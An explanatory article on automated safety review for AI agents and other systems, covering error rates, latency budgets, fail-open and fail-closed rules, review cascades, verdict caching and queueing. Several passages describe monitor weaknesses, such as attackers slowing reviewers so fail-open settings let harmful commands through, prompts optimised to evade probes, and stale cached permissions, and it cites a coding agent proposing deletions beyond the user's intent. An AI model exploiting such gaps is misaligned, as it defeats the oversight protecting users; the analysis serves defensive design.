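# Latency budgets, cascades and verdict caching in automated safety review

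## What automated safety review is and why time matters to it

In automated safety review, a model or program decides whether something may go ahead. Banks review payments this way, social networks review posts, and companies that run AI systems review what those systems write and do. People still make some of these decisions, but there are too many for them to consider each one carefully. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of the permission requests they see, and the company suspects that many click without reading. Software does not tire, but it has to be quick because a customer or a running program is usually waiting for the answer.

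A coding agent is an AI model that writes software and runs commands on a user's computer. Suppose a user asks one to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a project's code. The agent lists the branches on the team's shared server, selects those whose names fit a pattern, and proposes a shell command (a line of text that the computer executes) to delete them all. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* takes this case from the company's internal incident log. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine, and a deletion on the server is hard to undo.

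The *reviewer* is the model or program that judges whether the command may run. Its *verdict* is its decision to allow or block that command.

### The two errors

A verdict can be wrong in two ways. If the reviewer allows the deletion when the user didn't want it, that is a false negative, and colleagues may lose work. If the reviewer blocks the command when the user did want the shared branches deleted, that is a false positive, and the agent stalls needlessly. The *false-negative rate* is the share of harmful items that the reviewer allows. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless items that it blocks.

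Other names for the same quantities are common. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026), which describes a reviewer at the ride-hailing company Uber, uses "false-approved" and "false-blocked" rates. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) uses "missed detection risk" and "false alarm risk", based on the type II and type I errors of statistics. Most reviewers compute a score and block anything above a cut-off chosen by the operator. A stricter cut-off catches more harm but also blocks more harmless work, so a low value for one rate means little unless the other is also known.

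One rate is a fraction of the harmful items, and the other is a fraction of the harmless items. An operator can't calculate what fraction of blocks are mistakes from these rates alone, because it also depends on how common harmful items are.

If a company's coding agents propose 10,000 commands a day and 10 are harmful, a reviewer with a 1% false-positive rate blocks about 100 of the 9,990 harmless ones. If its false-negative rate is 10%, it also blocks nine of the ten harmful ones, so about one in twelve of its 109 blocks is correct. Halving the false-negative rate would catch one more harmful command every two days. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would prevent about 90 false blocks a day and make nearly half of the blocks correct. Overall accuracy is misleading here because a program that allowed every command would be right 99.9% of the time, more often than this reviewer.

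In general, if π is the share of items that are harmful, *t* the share of harmful items that the reviewer blocks (one minus the false-negative rate) and *f* the false-positive rate, then

share of blocks that are correct = π*t* / (π*t* + (1 − π)*f*).

When π is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless *f* is tiny too. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applies this argument to programs that search computer logs for break-ins. It assumes a small installation that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching ten records. Even a detector that missed nothing would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be genuine, and Axelsson expected the security officer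 to stop responding to alarms long before the share fell that low.

The same problem arises when reviewing AI agents. *StepShield* (2026), a study of when reviewers catch agents that go beyond their instructions, describes a model-based reviewer that catches 95.4% of such behaviour with a 5.6% false-positive rate. In its test set, where 8.1% of cases are harmful, 60% of the reviewer's alerts are correct. At the one-in-a-thousand rate in the example above, fewer than 2 in 100 would be. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested a detector that scores a random hijacked session above a random clean one 88% of the time. With 2% of sessions hijacked, it still raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one.

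The harm a false positive does depends on what happens next. If an alert goes to a human analyst, it takes up the analyst's time, the scarcest resource in the system. A coding agent whose command is blocked can often reach its goal another way, and Anthropic says a wrongful block in Claude Code usually causes a single retry. Operators of such agents can tolerate more false positives than Axelsson's security officer could, though false positives will still recur in a long task with hundreds of commands.

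### Latency and the slowest reviews

*Latency* is the time between an item reaching the reviewer and the verdict coming back. In *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026), an agent took 3.75 seconds for each step of its own work and waited another 1.57 seconds for a reviewer that gave a reason with each verdict. A simpler reviewer, which returned only "safe" or "unsafe", took 0.15 seconds. The *latency budget* is the longest time a reviewer may take before the system must act without it. Pal and colleagues aimed for less than 100 milliseconds for Uber's customer-facing agents, because the customer waits for one check on the request and another on the reply.

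An average describes latency poorly, because a few reviews take far longer than the rest. One version of *Reflex-Guard* (2026), a fast filter for prompts, has a median latency of 41 milliseconds and a mean of 53, but its 99th percentile is 326, meaning that one review in a hundred takes at least that long. Under a budget of 100 milliseconds, the typical review would finish in time, but of 10,000 reviews a day, at least 100 would miss the deadline. That is about as many as were wrongly blocked in the example with a 1% false-positive rate.

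Longer tasks are also more likely to include a slow review. If each review independently has a 1% chance of being slow, an agent that runs 100 commands has a 63% chance of at least one slow review. Users with long tasks will therefore encounter slow reviews regularly, and an operator who sets a deadline based on the median review time will see reviews miss it every day.

Latency is different from the amount of computation a review uses. Two reviewers running in parallel, for example, use twice as much computation as one but may take hardly any longer. Authors usually measure computation in model calls or in tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes, and many papers report it instead of time. *TACT-Bench* (2026), a set of attacks on agents that use tools, reports that its two model-based reviewers add 0.91 and 0.69 model calls per episode. Converting those figures into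 seconds requires knowing the model, the hardware and the load.

Model size is also a poor guide to speed. Pal and colleagues measured a median of 95 milliseconds for a model with 30 billion parameters and 170 milliseconds for one with 8 billion; the larger model activates only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token. In *Parallax* (2026), a small classifier of a type that normally answers within 50 milliseconds took 1.9 seconds, nearly all of it start-up overhead in the surrounding software. The more useful papers give both quantities. *StepGuard* (2026) reports 600 milliseconds and 196 tokens per review, with 4.22 reviews per task, for a total of 2.53 seconds, about 7% of the task's running time.

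### When the verdict comes too late

These delays matter only in *blocking review*, where the reviewer must finish before the item takes effect, as with the shell command. *After-the-fact review* lets the item through and examines it later. Abbasi and colleagues study after-the-fact review, using detectors that read the record of a finished session and send suspicious sessions to an analyst. A detector that catches 80% of hijacked sessions in this setting does so after they have finished, so it prevents none of them. After-the-fact review can take as long as it needs. It suits actions that someone can reverse, such as an edit to a file with a saved history, but it can only report a loss such as the deletion of shared branches.

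Blocking review needs a rule for when no verdict arrives in time. A system that *fails open* allows the item, and one that *fails closed* blocks it. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on clusters of machines, supports both. Its operators can attach an outside reviewer to any request that would change the cluster and set a time limit of 1 to 30 seconds, with a default of 10. Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* specifies that if the reviewer times out, the setting "Ignore" lets the request continue and "Fail", the default, rejects it.

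Cisco chose the opposite default for DefenseClaw, its tool for checking coding agents' actions. If the checking service is unreachable, the action goes ahead with a warning. Cisco's *Fail modes* argues that a brief gap in oversight does less damage than disabling a developer's tools whenever the service restarts. For regulated systems that cannot miss an inspection, Cisco recommends the stricter setting and an alarm that wakes someone when the service goes down.

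In the running example, suppose 1% of the 10,000 daily reviews time out, and harmful and harmless commands are equally likely to do so. Failing closed then blocks another 100 or so harmless commands a day, while failing open lets through one extra harmful command every ten days. For many developers, that extra risk is probably acceptable. But if harmful commands tend to be long and tangled, and so slow to review, or if an attacker can deliberately slow the reviewer down, failing open will let through extra harmful commands far more often than once every ten days.

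### Three ways to save time

The simplest method is a time limit, which guarantees that nobody waits beyond the budget. A late verdict risks a false negative if the system fails open and a false positive if it fails closed. A tight limit also restricts which reviewers an operator can use. The fastest model that Pal and colleagues tried had a median latency of 81 milliseconds, but it approved only 49% to 67% of legitimate requests. The model they deployed was 14 milliseconds slower and approved 99% or more. If the budget had been slightly smaller, Uber would have had to accept the less accurate model or find another design.

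A *cascade* is a sequence of reviewers in which a fast one screens everything and a slower one sees only what the first sends on. For the shell command, the first stage might be a list of fixed rules or a model that answers in one word, and the second a model that reasons at length about what the user asked for. In *Parallax*, fixed rules settle an action in under a millisecond, while the language model at the last stage takes 2.1 seconds at the median and 4.8 at the 99th percentile. The cascade is fast on average as long as few items reach the slow stage. Its characteristic danger is a false negative at the first stage. If that stage allows the branch deletion, the second never examines it. The second stage can also release a harmful command that the first had flagged.

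The third device, a *verdict cache*, avoids repeat reviews by storing earlier verdicts and returning them for matching items. The *cache key* is the set of features that must match before the system reuses a verdict. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that in Claude Code, the key for network connections is the host and port, which identify the machine and the service on it. A verdict to allow a connection stays valid until new content enters the conversation. Social networks do the same for images by matching them against stored fingerprints of pictures they have already judged.

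The main risk of a cache is false negatives, because a permission can stay in the cache after the facts that justified it have changed. A reviewer may correctly allow a command that deletes a branch nobody uses. If a colleague then adds a week's work to a branch of the same name and someone reruns the command an hour later, a cache keyed only on the command's text would allow it again. Old refusals can cause false positives in the same way. Including the branch's latest contents in the key would prevent this mistake, but fewer commands would match, so the cache would save less time.

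### What theory, experiments and records can establish

The formula for the share of correct blocks follows from its assumptions, so it holds for every reviewer, whether it reads log files or shell commands. It shows which quantity an operator should try to improve, but it doesn't provide the values needed to calculate the share. Axelsson called the probabilities in the 1999 calculation subjective and asked for measurements to replace them.

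In a controlled experiment, researchers know which items are harmful, usually because they put them there, so they can measure both error rates. They can also change the time limit or the cache key while holding everything else fixed. The weakness is that the experiment may not resemble real use. In the eleven evaluations of agent detectors that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, far more than a working system is likely to see. The choice of harmless items also affects the results. When Abbasi and colleagues varied only the proportion of innocent sessions that look suspicious, the share of one detector's alerts that were correct changed from 3.9% to 11.7%.

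Records of deployed systems show the real mixture of items and the real delays, including slow reviews a short laboratory test may never produce. They are good evidence on latency and fairly good evidence on false positives, since people tend to complain when their work is blocked. False negatives are much harder to detect, because a harmful command that the reviewer allowed looks like any other until somebody notices the damage. Anthropic measured its reviewer's false-positive rate on 10,000 real actions by its own employees. For the false-negative rate, it had 52 real cases, each of which required an agent to attempt something dangerous and a person to catch and label it. The company added 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, which give a steadier estimate, but only for the kinds of leak its staff thought to generate.

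## The arithmetic of a cheap check followed by an expensive one

A two-stage cascade can block an item when either stage flags it, or only when both do. Claude Code's auto mode and Constitutional Classifiers++ (Anthropic's filter against requests for dangerous information) block only when both stages flag the item. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces this design to Viola and Jones, whose 2001 object detector used a lightweight layer to discard most of the easy negatives and heavier computation for the ambiguous cases. Doctors do the same when they use a laboratory test to decide who gets a scan. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) collects the statistics of such sequences, and most of them also apply to automated review.

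### Recall, false positives and cost

If the first stage flags a share *r*₁ of harmful items and the second stage blocks a share *r*₂ of those, the cascade blocks *r*₁ × *r*₂ of all harmful items. This product is the cascade's *recall*, which is one minus its false-negative rate. If the corresponding shares for harmless items are *f*₁ and *f*₂, the false-positive rate is *f*₁ × *f*₂. Both products are exact if *r*₂ and *f*₂ are the rates for items that the first stage has already flagged. Second-stage rates measured on ordinary traffic may be quite different.

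Every item incurs the first stage's cost, *c*₁, and the escalated share *e* also incurs the second stage's cost, *c*₂. The average cost per item is therefore *c*₁ + *e* × *c*₂, where

*e* = π*r*₁ + (1 − π)*f*₁

and π is again the share of items that are harmful.

Take a system in which 1 item in 1,000 is harmful, with *r*₁ = 0.95, *f*₁ = 0.08, *r*₂ = 0.90 and *f*₂ = 0.05. The first stage costs 1 unit per item and the second costs 20. Out of a million items:

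| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arriving | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Cleared by the first stage | 50 | 919,080 | 919,130 |
| Escalated | 950 | 79,920 | 80,870 |
| Released by the second stage | 95 | 75,924 | 76,019 |
| Blocked | 855 | 3,996 | 4,851 |

Together, the two stages have a recall of 85.5% and a false-positive rate of 0.4%. The first stage escalates about 8.1% of inputs, so the system uses an average of about 2.6 units per input (1 + 0.081 × 20), instead of the 20 it would use if it ran the second stage on everything. About 18% of its blocks are correct, compared with 1.2% if it blocked everything the first stage flagged.

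The same formula gives the average latency, but the average hides the slow cases here too. If the first stage takes 0.1 seconds and the second takes 2, the mean is 0.26 seconds, but one item in twelve takes 2.1 seconds. A latency budget of one second would cut off every escalated item before the second stage could judge it.

When harm is rare, nearly all escalated items are harmless, so the escalation rate is almost the same as the first stage's false-positive rate. Halving *f*₁ in the example would reduce the average cost from 2.6 units to 1.8, while halving the amount of harm would hardly change it. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) therefore sets a monitor's cut-off using only its scores on benign traffic, at a false-positive rate that the available review capacity can handle. This can fail when the first stage gives coarse scores. If 10% of harmless items receive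 the highest possible score, any cut-off that flags anything will flag at least 10% of them, and an operator with the capacity to escalate only 5% has no usable setting.

Of the 145 harmful items that get through in the example, 50 never reach the second stage, so even a perfect second stage would raise recall only to 95%. The usual remedy is to loosen the first stage's cut-off so that it flags more items. If this raised *r*₁ to 0.99 and *f*₁ to 0.20, the first stage would miss only 10 harmful items per million arrivals, and the average cost would rise to about 5 units.

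### Correlated errors

It is tempting to measure each stage separately and multiply the results. That is correct only if the stages err independently. Let *a* and *b* be the shares of harmless items that the two stages would flag if each saw all the traffic, and let ρ be the correlation between their flags. The share that both flag is

*ab* + ρ√(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*)),

and the same identity holds for harmful items.

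Suppose the figures in the example came from separate tests on ordinary traffic, and the true correlation between the stages is 0.39. The false-positive rate is then 2.7% instead of 0.4%, and the share of blocks that are correct falls from 18% to about 3%. Recall improves slightly, from 85.5% to 88%, because a second stage that resembles the first tends to confirm its correct flags as well as its mistakes. Correlation therefore mainly adds false positives in a cascade that blocks only when both stages agree. In a stack of filters where any one can block, it increases missed harm because the filters fail on the same harmful items.

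A correlation of 0.39 is not an extreme assumption. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that average among nine language models from seven companies that judged whether one sentence followed from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Together they carried about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. The task was not safety review, so the figure indicates only the rough size of the problem. A more accurate second stage may not help, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong.

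The medical data show how much the second test's false-positive rate can depend on the first result. Fanshawe and colleagues report on patients who took the same bowel cancer test twice. Among the 1,299 without cancer, the second test was positive for 63 of the 129 who had tested positive the first time (49%), but for only 48 of the other 1,170 (4%). Repeating an identical test is the worst case, but an operator who uses a small and a large model from the same family may come close to it.

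With more than two stages, even the pairwise correlations are not enough to predict how the whole system will perform. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that no cascade, vote or router that returns one of its members' answers can be right more often than 1 − β, where β is the share of questions on which every member is wrong. Across 67 models, β was 5.2% on a set of mathematics problems, while the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. Every model missed only 17 problems, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the result suggests that pairwise correlations understate how often all the models fail together. An operator is better off measuring the assembled system. When Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested a stack of seven safeguards, it refused 83% of a set of harmless prompts, compared with the 60% implied by the members'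 separate results.

### Using both scores

A strict sequence ignores how far an item's first-stage score exceeded the cut-off, because the second stage alone decides what happens to flagged items. Averaging the two scores keeps that information. With a cut-off of 0.5, an item that scores 0.9 at the first stage and 0.45 at the second would pass under a strict sequence, but its average of 0.675 would block it.

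*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar et al., 2025) tests a cascade that starts with a probe, a classifier that needs very little compute because it reads activations a model has already computed. The cascade sends the items about which the probe is least certain to a language model and averages the two scores. The combination ranked items better than either part alone in most pairings, including some where the language model was weaker than the probe. This suggests that the two make different mistakes, which is plausible because the probe reads activations and the language model reads text. With one fine-tuned language model, the combination did at least as well when the model saw only 40% of the traffic as the model did alone on all of it. The exception to the improvement was the strongest language model tested, which the cascade approached with much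 less compute but did not beat.

The same experiments show why a probe works better as a first stage than as a final judge. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations, against 55% for the best language model. It caught far more at false-positive rates of 20% to 40%, which are acceptable in a first stage if the second stage removes the false positives. However, averaging the two stages' scores dilutes a good second opinion as well as a bad one, and it does nothing for items that the first stage clears without a second score.

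### Auditing the items that the first stage cleared

An operator who learns the truth only about escalated items can estimate *r*₂ but not *r*₁. Medical statisticians call this partial verification, and Fanshawe and colleagues list it among the common sources of bias in studies of test sequences. The operator can correct for it by examining a random sample of cleared items, but in the example such a sample would contain, on average, only about one missed harm per 18,000 items (50 of 919,130).

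Lawyers face the same problem when software searches millions of documents for evidence and someone has to check the ones it left out. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes the profession's "odd fixation" on samples of 2,399 documents, a size that gives a margin of error of two percentage points. An auditor who drew 2,399 cleared items in the example would find no missed harm 88% of the time. That result would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with about 1,150 missed harms per million arrivals, which would put first-stage recall at 45% instead of 95%. The auditor needs about 55,000 items for a 95% chance of finding at least one miss, and about 184,000 to find ten on average.

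Small samples also tend to overestimate recall. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, works through a search that found 1,000 of 4,000 relevant documents, a recall of 25%. Estimates based on samples of 100 retrieved and 100 rejected documents average 31%, and the estimate is 100% whenever the rejected sample contains nothing relevant. Webber points out that this creates a perverse incentive for people who audit their own search, since looking at fewer documents tends to raise their recall estimate.

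Using the second stage to label the sample reduces the human work but brings back the base-rate problem. Even if the second stage wrongly flagged only 1% of cleared items, it would raise about 550 false alarms in a sample of 55,000, alongside about three genuine misses. Any harm that both stages miss would still go undetected.

Unequal sampling is more promising. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Manickavasagam, 2026) describes a system that samples risky and widely viewed posts more heavily, then corrects for the unequal chances so that the estimate stays unbiased. The system had run daily for over a year. A cascade could use the same method by sampling most heavily just below the first stage's cut-off. If 40 of the 50 misses lay in the top-scoring 5% of cleared items, a sample of 10,000 from that band would find about nine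 of them. The other ten, which the first stage scored as plainly harmless, would be spread over 870,000 items, too sparsely to measure well with a sample of any practical size.

### Which items to escalate

The classical rule is to escalate when the first stage is unsure. Chow worked it out in 1970 for classifiers that may decline to answer. If a wrong verdict carries a loss of 1, declining carries a loss of *c*, and the item is harmful with probability *p*, then the expected loss is *p* for allowing the item, 1 − *p* for blocking it, and *c* for declining. Declining is therefore best when *p* lies between *c* and 1 − *c*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the example of *c* = 0.2, where the classifier declines when *p* is between 0.2 and 0.8 and decides alone otherwise.

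In safety review, the two errors are rarely equally bad. Suppose a missed harm is 100 times as bad as a false block, an expert call is a twentieth as bad as a false block, and the expert is always right. By the same comparison, the first stage should escalate anything with between a 0.05% (1 in 2,000) and a 95% chance of being harmful, and block anything above that without asking the expert. A sensible first stage therefore escalates items that are almost certainly harmless, like those in the example, nearly 99% of which are harmless.

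The rule assumes that *p* is known. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work showing that the rule performs poorly when the probability estimates have significant errors. McKenzie and colleagues found their probes' scores imperfectly calibrated, so they ranked the items in each batch and escalated those nearest the median score. That is reasonable for their test sets, in which half the conversations were high-stakes. Where 1 item in 1,000 is harmful, the items nearest the median are ordinary traffic, and the same method would use most of its expert calls on items that don't need review.

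There is a deeper objection to uncertainty as a guide, which is that it takes no account of the expert. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derive the best possible rule for two models. Keeping an item carries the first model's chance of error. Escalating it carries the second model's chance of error plus the cost of the call. So the system should escalate exactly when

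P(second model is right) − P(first model is right) > *c*.

The first model's confidence produces the same ranking when the second model is equally reliable on every item. Confidence is a poor guide when the second model is good on some kinds of item and poor on others, because an item that is hard for the first model may be even harder for the second. Noisy labels cause similar waste, since neither model can do better than chance on items whose labels are random. If the traffic changes after training, a given level of confidence may also no longer correspond to the same accuracy.

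### Calibrate-Then-Delegate

The difficulty with the optimal rule is that the system would have to run the expert to find out whether running it was worthwhile. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, train a second probe to predict the answer. For an item *x* whose correct label is *y*, they define the *delegation value* as

*v*(*x*, *y*) = P_expert(*y* | *x*) − P_probe(*y* | *x*),

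the extra probability that the expert assigns to the correct label. They compute it on past items, where they have the label and both scores, and train the new probe to estimate it from the same activations that the safety probe reads. In use, the system calls the expert whenever the estimate exceeds a threshold λ, and the expert's score then replaces the safety probe's. Each item gets its decision on arrival. McKenzie and colleagues' method has to collect a batch first, which would keep users waiting in a blocking review.

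Two of the paper's cases show how the uncertainty rule and the delegation-value probe differ. The safety probe correctly rated a wrist-scan report as low-stakes, but its score was close enough to the batch median that the uncertainty rule sent the report to the expert, which got it wrong. In a conversation about damaging someone's car, the safety probe's score was wrong but high-confidence, so the uncertainty rule didn't call the expert. The delegation-value probe sent only the second case to the expert.

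An operator with limited capacity can choose λ to minimize error while capping the share of items that go to the expert. An operator with a safety target can instead choose λ to minimize expert calls while capping the error rate. In both cases, the method guarantees with a chosen probability, such as 90%, that the true value of the capped rate over all future traffic stays within the cap.

Calibration uses two sets of labelled items held out from training. On the first set, the method measures the escalation rate and error for a grid of thresholds and discards any threshold that another beats on both. It then tests the remaining thresholds on the second set in a fixed order, from lowest to highest escalation rate if the cap is on expert calls, or from lowest to highest first-set error if the cap is on error. For each threshold, the null hypothesis is that the true rate exceeds the cap, and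 testing stops at the first threshold for which a binomial test fails to reject it. Among the thresholds that passed, the method picks the one that does best on the other objective. Stopping at the first failure allows the method to test many thresholds without multiplying the chance of a false pass.

To pass the test, the observed escalation rate must be below the cap by a safety margin. With about 555 items in the test set, roughly the number in the paper's experiments, certifying a 30% cap at 90% confidence requires an observed rate of about 27% or less. The system can always meet a cap on expert calls by never calling the expert, but it may be unable to meet a cap on error, in which case the method returns no threshold.

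Pona and colleagues tested the method on four of McKenzie and colleagues' datasets, with probes on a one-billion-parameter model. With a strong expert and a cap of 35% on the share of items sent to it, accuracy was 2.8 percentage points higher than under the uncertainty rule. With an expert that was worse than the safety probe on average, the gain was 6.6 points, and the method sent the expert no more than about 35% of items even when the cap allowed 80%. These gains came from fairly rough estimates of delegation value, whose rank correlation with the true values was 0.33 for the strong expert and 0.57 for the weak one.

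The guarantees held in 500 trials, each with a random division of the data. The full method exceeded a 30% cap on calls to the strong expert in 3.0% of trials, within the guaranteed limit of 10%. It missed a minimum accuracy of 80% in 5.6% of trials, compared with 43.6% for a simpler procedure that accepted any threshold whose observed error met the target. However, the full method returned a threshold in only 66% of trials. When it did, it called the expert on an average of 45% of items, while the simpler procedure called it on 21%.

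An accuracy guarantee of this kind would be of little use in the earlier example, where allowing everything is 99.9% accurate. The tests used equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes items, which hides the problem. The method accepts other measures of loss, so an operator could cap the false-negative rate instead. But then only harmful items count towards the test. Certifying a false-negative rate below 10% with 90% confidence takes at least 22 harmful items, even if the cascade catches every one. If 1 in 1,000 items is harmful, the operator would have to label about 22,000 random items to find that many.

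### When the traffic changes or an adversary chooses it

Both guarantees assume that the calibration items and the future items are independent draws from one distribution. A change in the kind of traffic threatens a cap on expert calls more than a change in the amount of harm does. If harm became ten times as common in the worked example, the escalation rate would rise only from 8.1% to 8.9%. But with a cap of 20%, Pona and colleagues' method sent 31.8% of conversations about online harm to the strong expert, and only 7.5% of those involving software tools. If conversations about online harm came to dominate and the threshold stayed the same, the escalation rate would climb towards 32%, exceeding the cap even though the calibration had been done correctly.

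An adversary chooses prompts to evade the check instead of drawing them from the distribution. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a probe that, on ordinary prompts, ranked a random harmful prompt above a random benign one 93% of the time, but it blocked none of the prompts that an attacker had optimised against it. If that probe were the first stage of a cascade that blocks only what both stages flag, *r*₁ and overall recall would be close to zero for that attacker, however good the second stage was. The delegation-value probe offers doubtful protection, because it reads the same activations and may well fail on the same prompts. The performance of reviewers that use more compute also varies with the attack. One classifier with eight billion parameters let through 3% of one attacker's attempts and 19% of another's.

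*When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that sets two cut-offs on the first check's score. It allows items above the higher cut-off, blocks those below the lower one, and sends the rest to an expert, adjusting the cut-offs after each expert verdict. It also sends the expert a small random share of the items it would otherwise allow or block by score alone, because a run of wrongly allowed items could otherwise go undetected. This keeps the share of harmful items allowed without an expert call below a target plus a margin for any sequence of items, even if an adversary reacts to earlier verdicts. The proof treats the expert's verdict as the truth, so the guarantee doesn't cover harm that the expert would also miss. In tests on small Sudoku puzzles, the method solved 43.1% with 2.87 expert calls per puzzle, while calling the expert at every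 step solved 44.2% with 5.32.

When harm is rare, the guarantee is weak because its margin is wide. The margin's main term is √(2 ln(4/δ) / (*Nq*)), where *N* is the number of harmful items so far, *q* is the share of confident cases that get a random check, and δ is the permitted chance of failure. In the worked example, a million items include 1,000 harmful ones. With *q* at 1% and δ at 10%, this term alone is 86 percentage points, which makes the guarantee useless. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 300 million items. Checking 10% of the confident cases would lower that to 30 million but raise the average cost from 2.6 units to about 4.5.

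## What theory predicts about deadlines, queues and hostile timing

The cost figures for a cascade assume that the second stage is always available. On a busy system, escalated items queue, so a review that takes a tenth of a second can miss a two-second deadline because of the items ahead of it.

### From load to missed deadlines

The simplest model is a single queue. Items arrive at random at an average rate of λ a second, and one reviewer takes them in order. Its review times follow an exponential distribution, in which most reviews are short and a few are much longer, and it completes an average of μ reviews a second while it is busy. As long as λ is below μ, the reviewer is busy for a share ρ = λ/μ of the time, and a new item finds *n* others ahead of it with probability (1 − ρ)ρⁿ. It must then wait for *n* + 1 reviews, including its own. Averaging over *n* shows that the total time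 is also exponential, with mean 1/(μ − λ). The share of reviews that take longer than a latency budget of *D* seconds is therefore

*m* = exp(−(μ − λ)*D*).

Suppose the reviewer can handle 10 items a second and the budget is 2 seconds. At 8 arrivals a second, 1.8% of reviews are late. The share rises to 13.5% at 9 a second and 37% at 9.5, so increasing traffic by less than a fifth makes late reviews about twenty times as common. Almost all of the lateness comes from waiting in the queue, since only about two reviews in a billion would take more than 2 seconds on an idle reviewer.

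The formula depends on spare capacity measured in reviews per second, not as a percentage of the total. Keeping late reviews below 1% with this budget takes 2.3 spare reviews a second, however many the reviewer can handle. A reviewer that can handle 10 a second can therefore be busy 77% of the time, and one that can handle 100 can be busy nearly 98% of the time. This favours one large shared reviewer over several small ones.

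In a cascade, λ is the rate at which the first stage escalates items. In the earlier worked example, the first stage escalates 8.1% of items, so 8 escalations a second correspond to total traffic of about 99 items a second. At that traffic, if the first stage's false-positive rate rose from 8% to 9.5%, more than a third of second-stage reviews would be late. The looser first-stage cut-off that raised *r*₁ to 99% would send about 20 items a second to a reviewer that can handle 10, so the queue would keep growing.

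### What a late review becomes

Let *m* be the share of items for which the second stage misses its deadline. When it answers in time, let *t* be the share of harmful items it blocks and *f* the share of harmless items it blocks. If lateness is unrelated to harm, the stage's effective false-negative rate is 1 − (1 − *m*)*t* when the system fails open, and its effective false-positive rate is *m* + (1 − *m*)*f* when the system fails closed.

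A third option is to fall back on the cheap verdict. In a cascade this needs some care, because the first stage has flagged every item in the queue, so reusing its verdict would be the same as failing closed. The operator has to set a second, stricter cut-off on the first stage's score. Suppose 60% of the harmful items in the queue exceed it, and 20% of the harmless ones. With *t* = 0.90 and *f* = 0.05, as before, a million items containing 1,000 harmful ones give these results:

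| Rule for late reviews | Harmful allowed, λ = 8 | Harmless blocked, λ = 8 | Harmful allowed, λ = 9.5 | Harmless blocked, λ = 9.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail open | 161 | 3,923 | 460 | 2,526 |
| Fail closed | 143 | 5,387 | 110 | 31,927 |
| Cheap verdict | 150 | 4,216 | 250 | 8,406 |

With no late reviews, the cascade would allow 145 harmful items and block 3,996 harmless ones. At the higher load, failing open allows three times as many harmful items, and failing closed blocks eight times as many harmless ones, although neither model has become less accurate.

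A more accurate reviewer can make results worse if it is slower. Suppose a replacement for the second stage halves its false-negative rate, from 10% to 5%, but takes 15% longer. At 8 arrivals a second, late reviews rise from 1.8% to 25%. If the system fails open, the stage's effective false-negative rate rises from 12% to 29%.

Operators have adopted different rules for when a safety check fails or runs late. In 2024, Microsoft's *Content filtering* specified that if the filter on its hosted OpenAI models was down or too slow, the request would complete unfiltered and an error message would notify the customer's software. *PolicyGuard* (2026), a filter that keeps confidential data out of prompts to coding agents, blocks if its check hasn't finished after 10 seconds, on the grounds that a leak is irreversible and a false alarm is only inconvenient. *The Alignment Flywheel* (2026) divides actions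 by risk. High-risk actions fail closed, and lower-risk ones may fail open if the system logs and escalates them. This seems the best of the three rules when an operator can tell high-risk actions from lower-risk ones without running the slow reviewer.

Blocking is sometimes unsafe, however. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by language models, fails closed for ordinary actions but can authorise a few emergency ones in advance, such as stopping or releasing a dangerous grip. Without that exception, a reviewer failure could prevent the robot from making itself safe.

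### Bursts, long reviews and full queues

Real traffic is burstier than the random-arrivals model assumes. *LLM Inference Under Bursty Workload Distribution* (2026) cites production records in which requests to language models come in sudden spikes followed by lulls. *EAServe* (2026) made arrivals at a model server burstier while keeping the average rate the same. Throughput fell by only 3%, but the 99th percentile of the time to the first word of output rose by 62%, from 10.2 to 16.5 seconds. An operator who watched only the number of completed reviews would hardly notice a burst that made many of them miss their deadline. *An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling* (2026) points out that the random-arrivals model is too optimistic under bursts, increasingly so near full load, so operators can allow a margin for the error.

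Long reviews also do more damage than their average suggests, because everything behind them waits. For any distribution of review times, the mean wait before a review starts is

*W* = ρ*S*(1 + *C*²) / (2(1 − ρ)),

where *S* is the mean review time and *C*² is its variance divided by *S*². The exponential model has *C*² = 1. Sundaresan (2026), in *Clairvoyant*, timed a small language model on a laptop and found means of 2 seconds for short answers and 30 for long ones. A mixture of nine short answers to one long answer has a *C*² of about 3, which doubles the mean wait at the same load. Large servers soften this by working on many requests at once. A reviewer that always answers in one word avoids most of it, since its review times hardly vary. Uber's reviewer works this way, and Pal and colleagues found that its 90th-percentile latency rose only from 57 to 61 milliseconds as load increased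 tenfold, from 5 to 50 requests a second.

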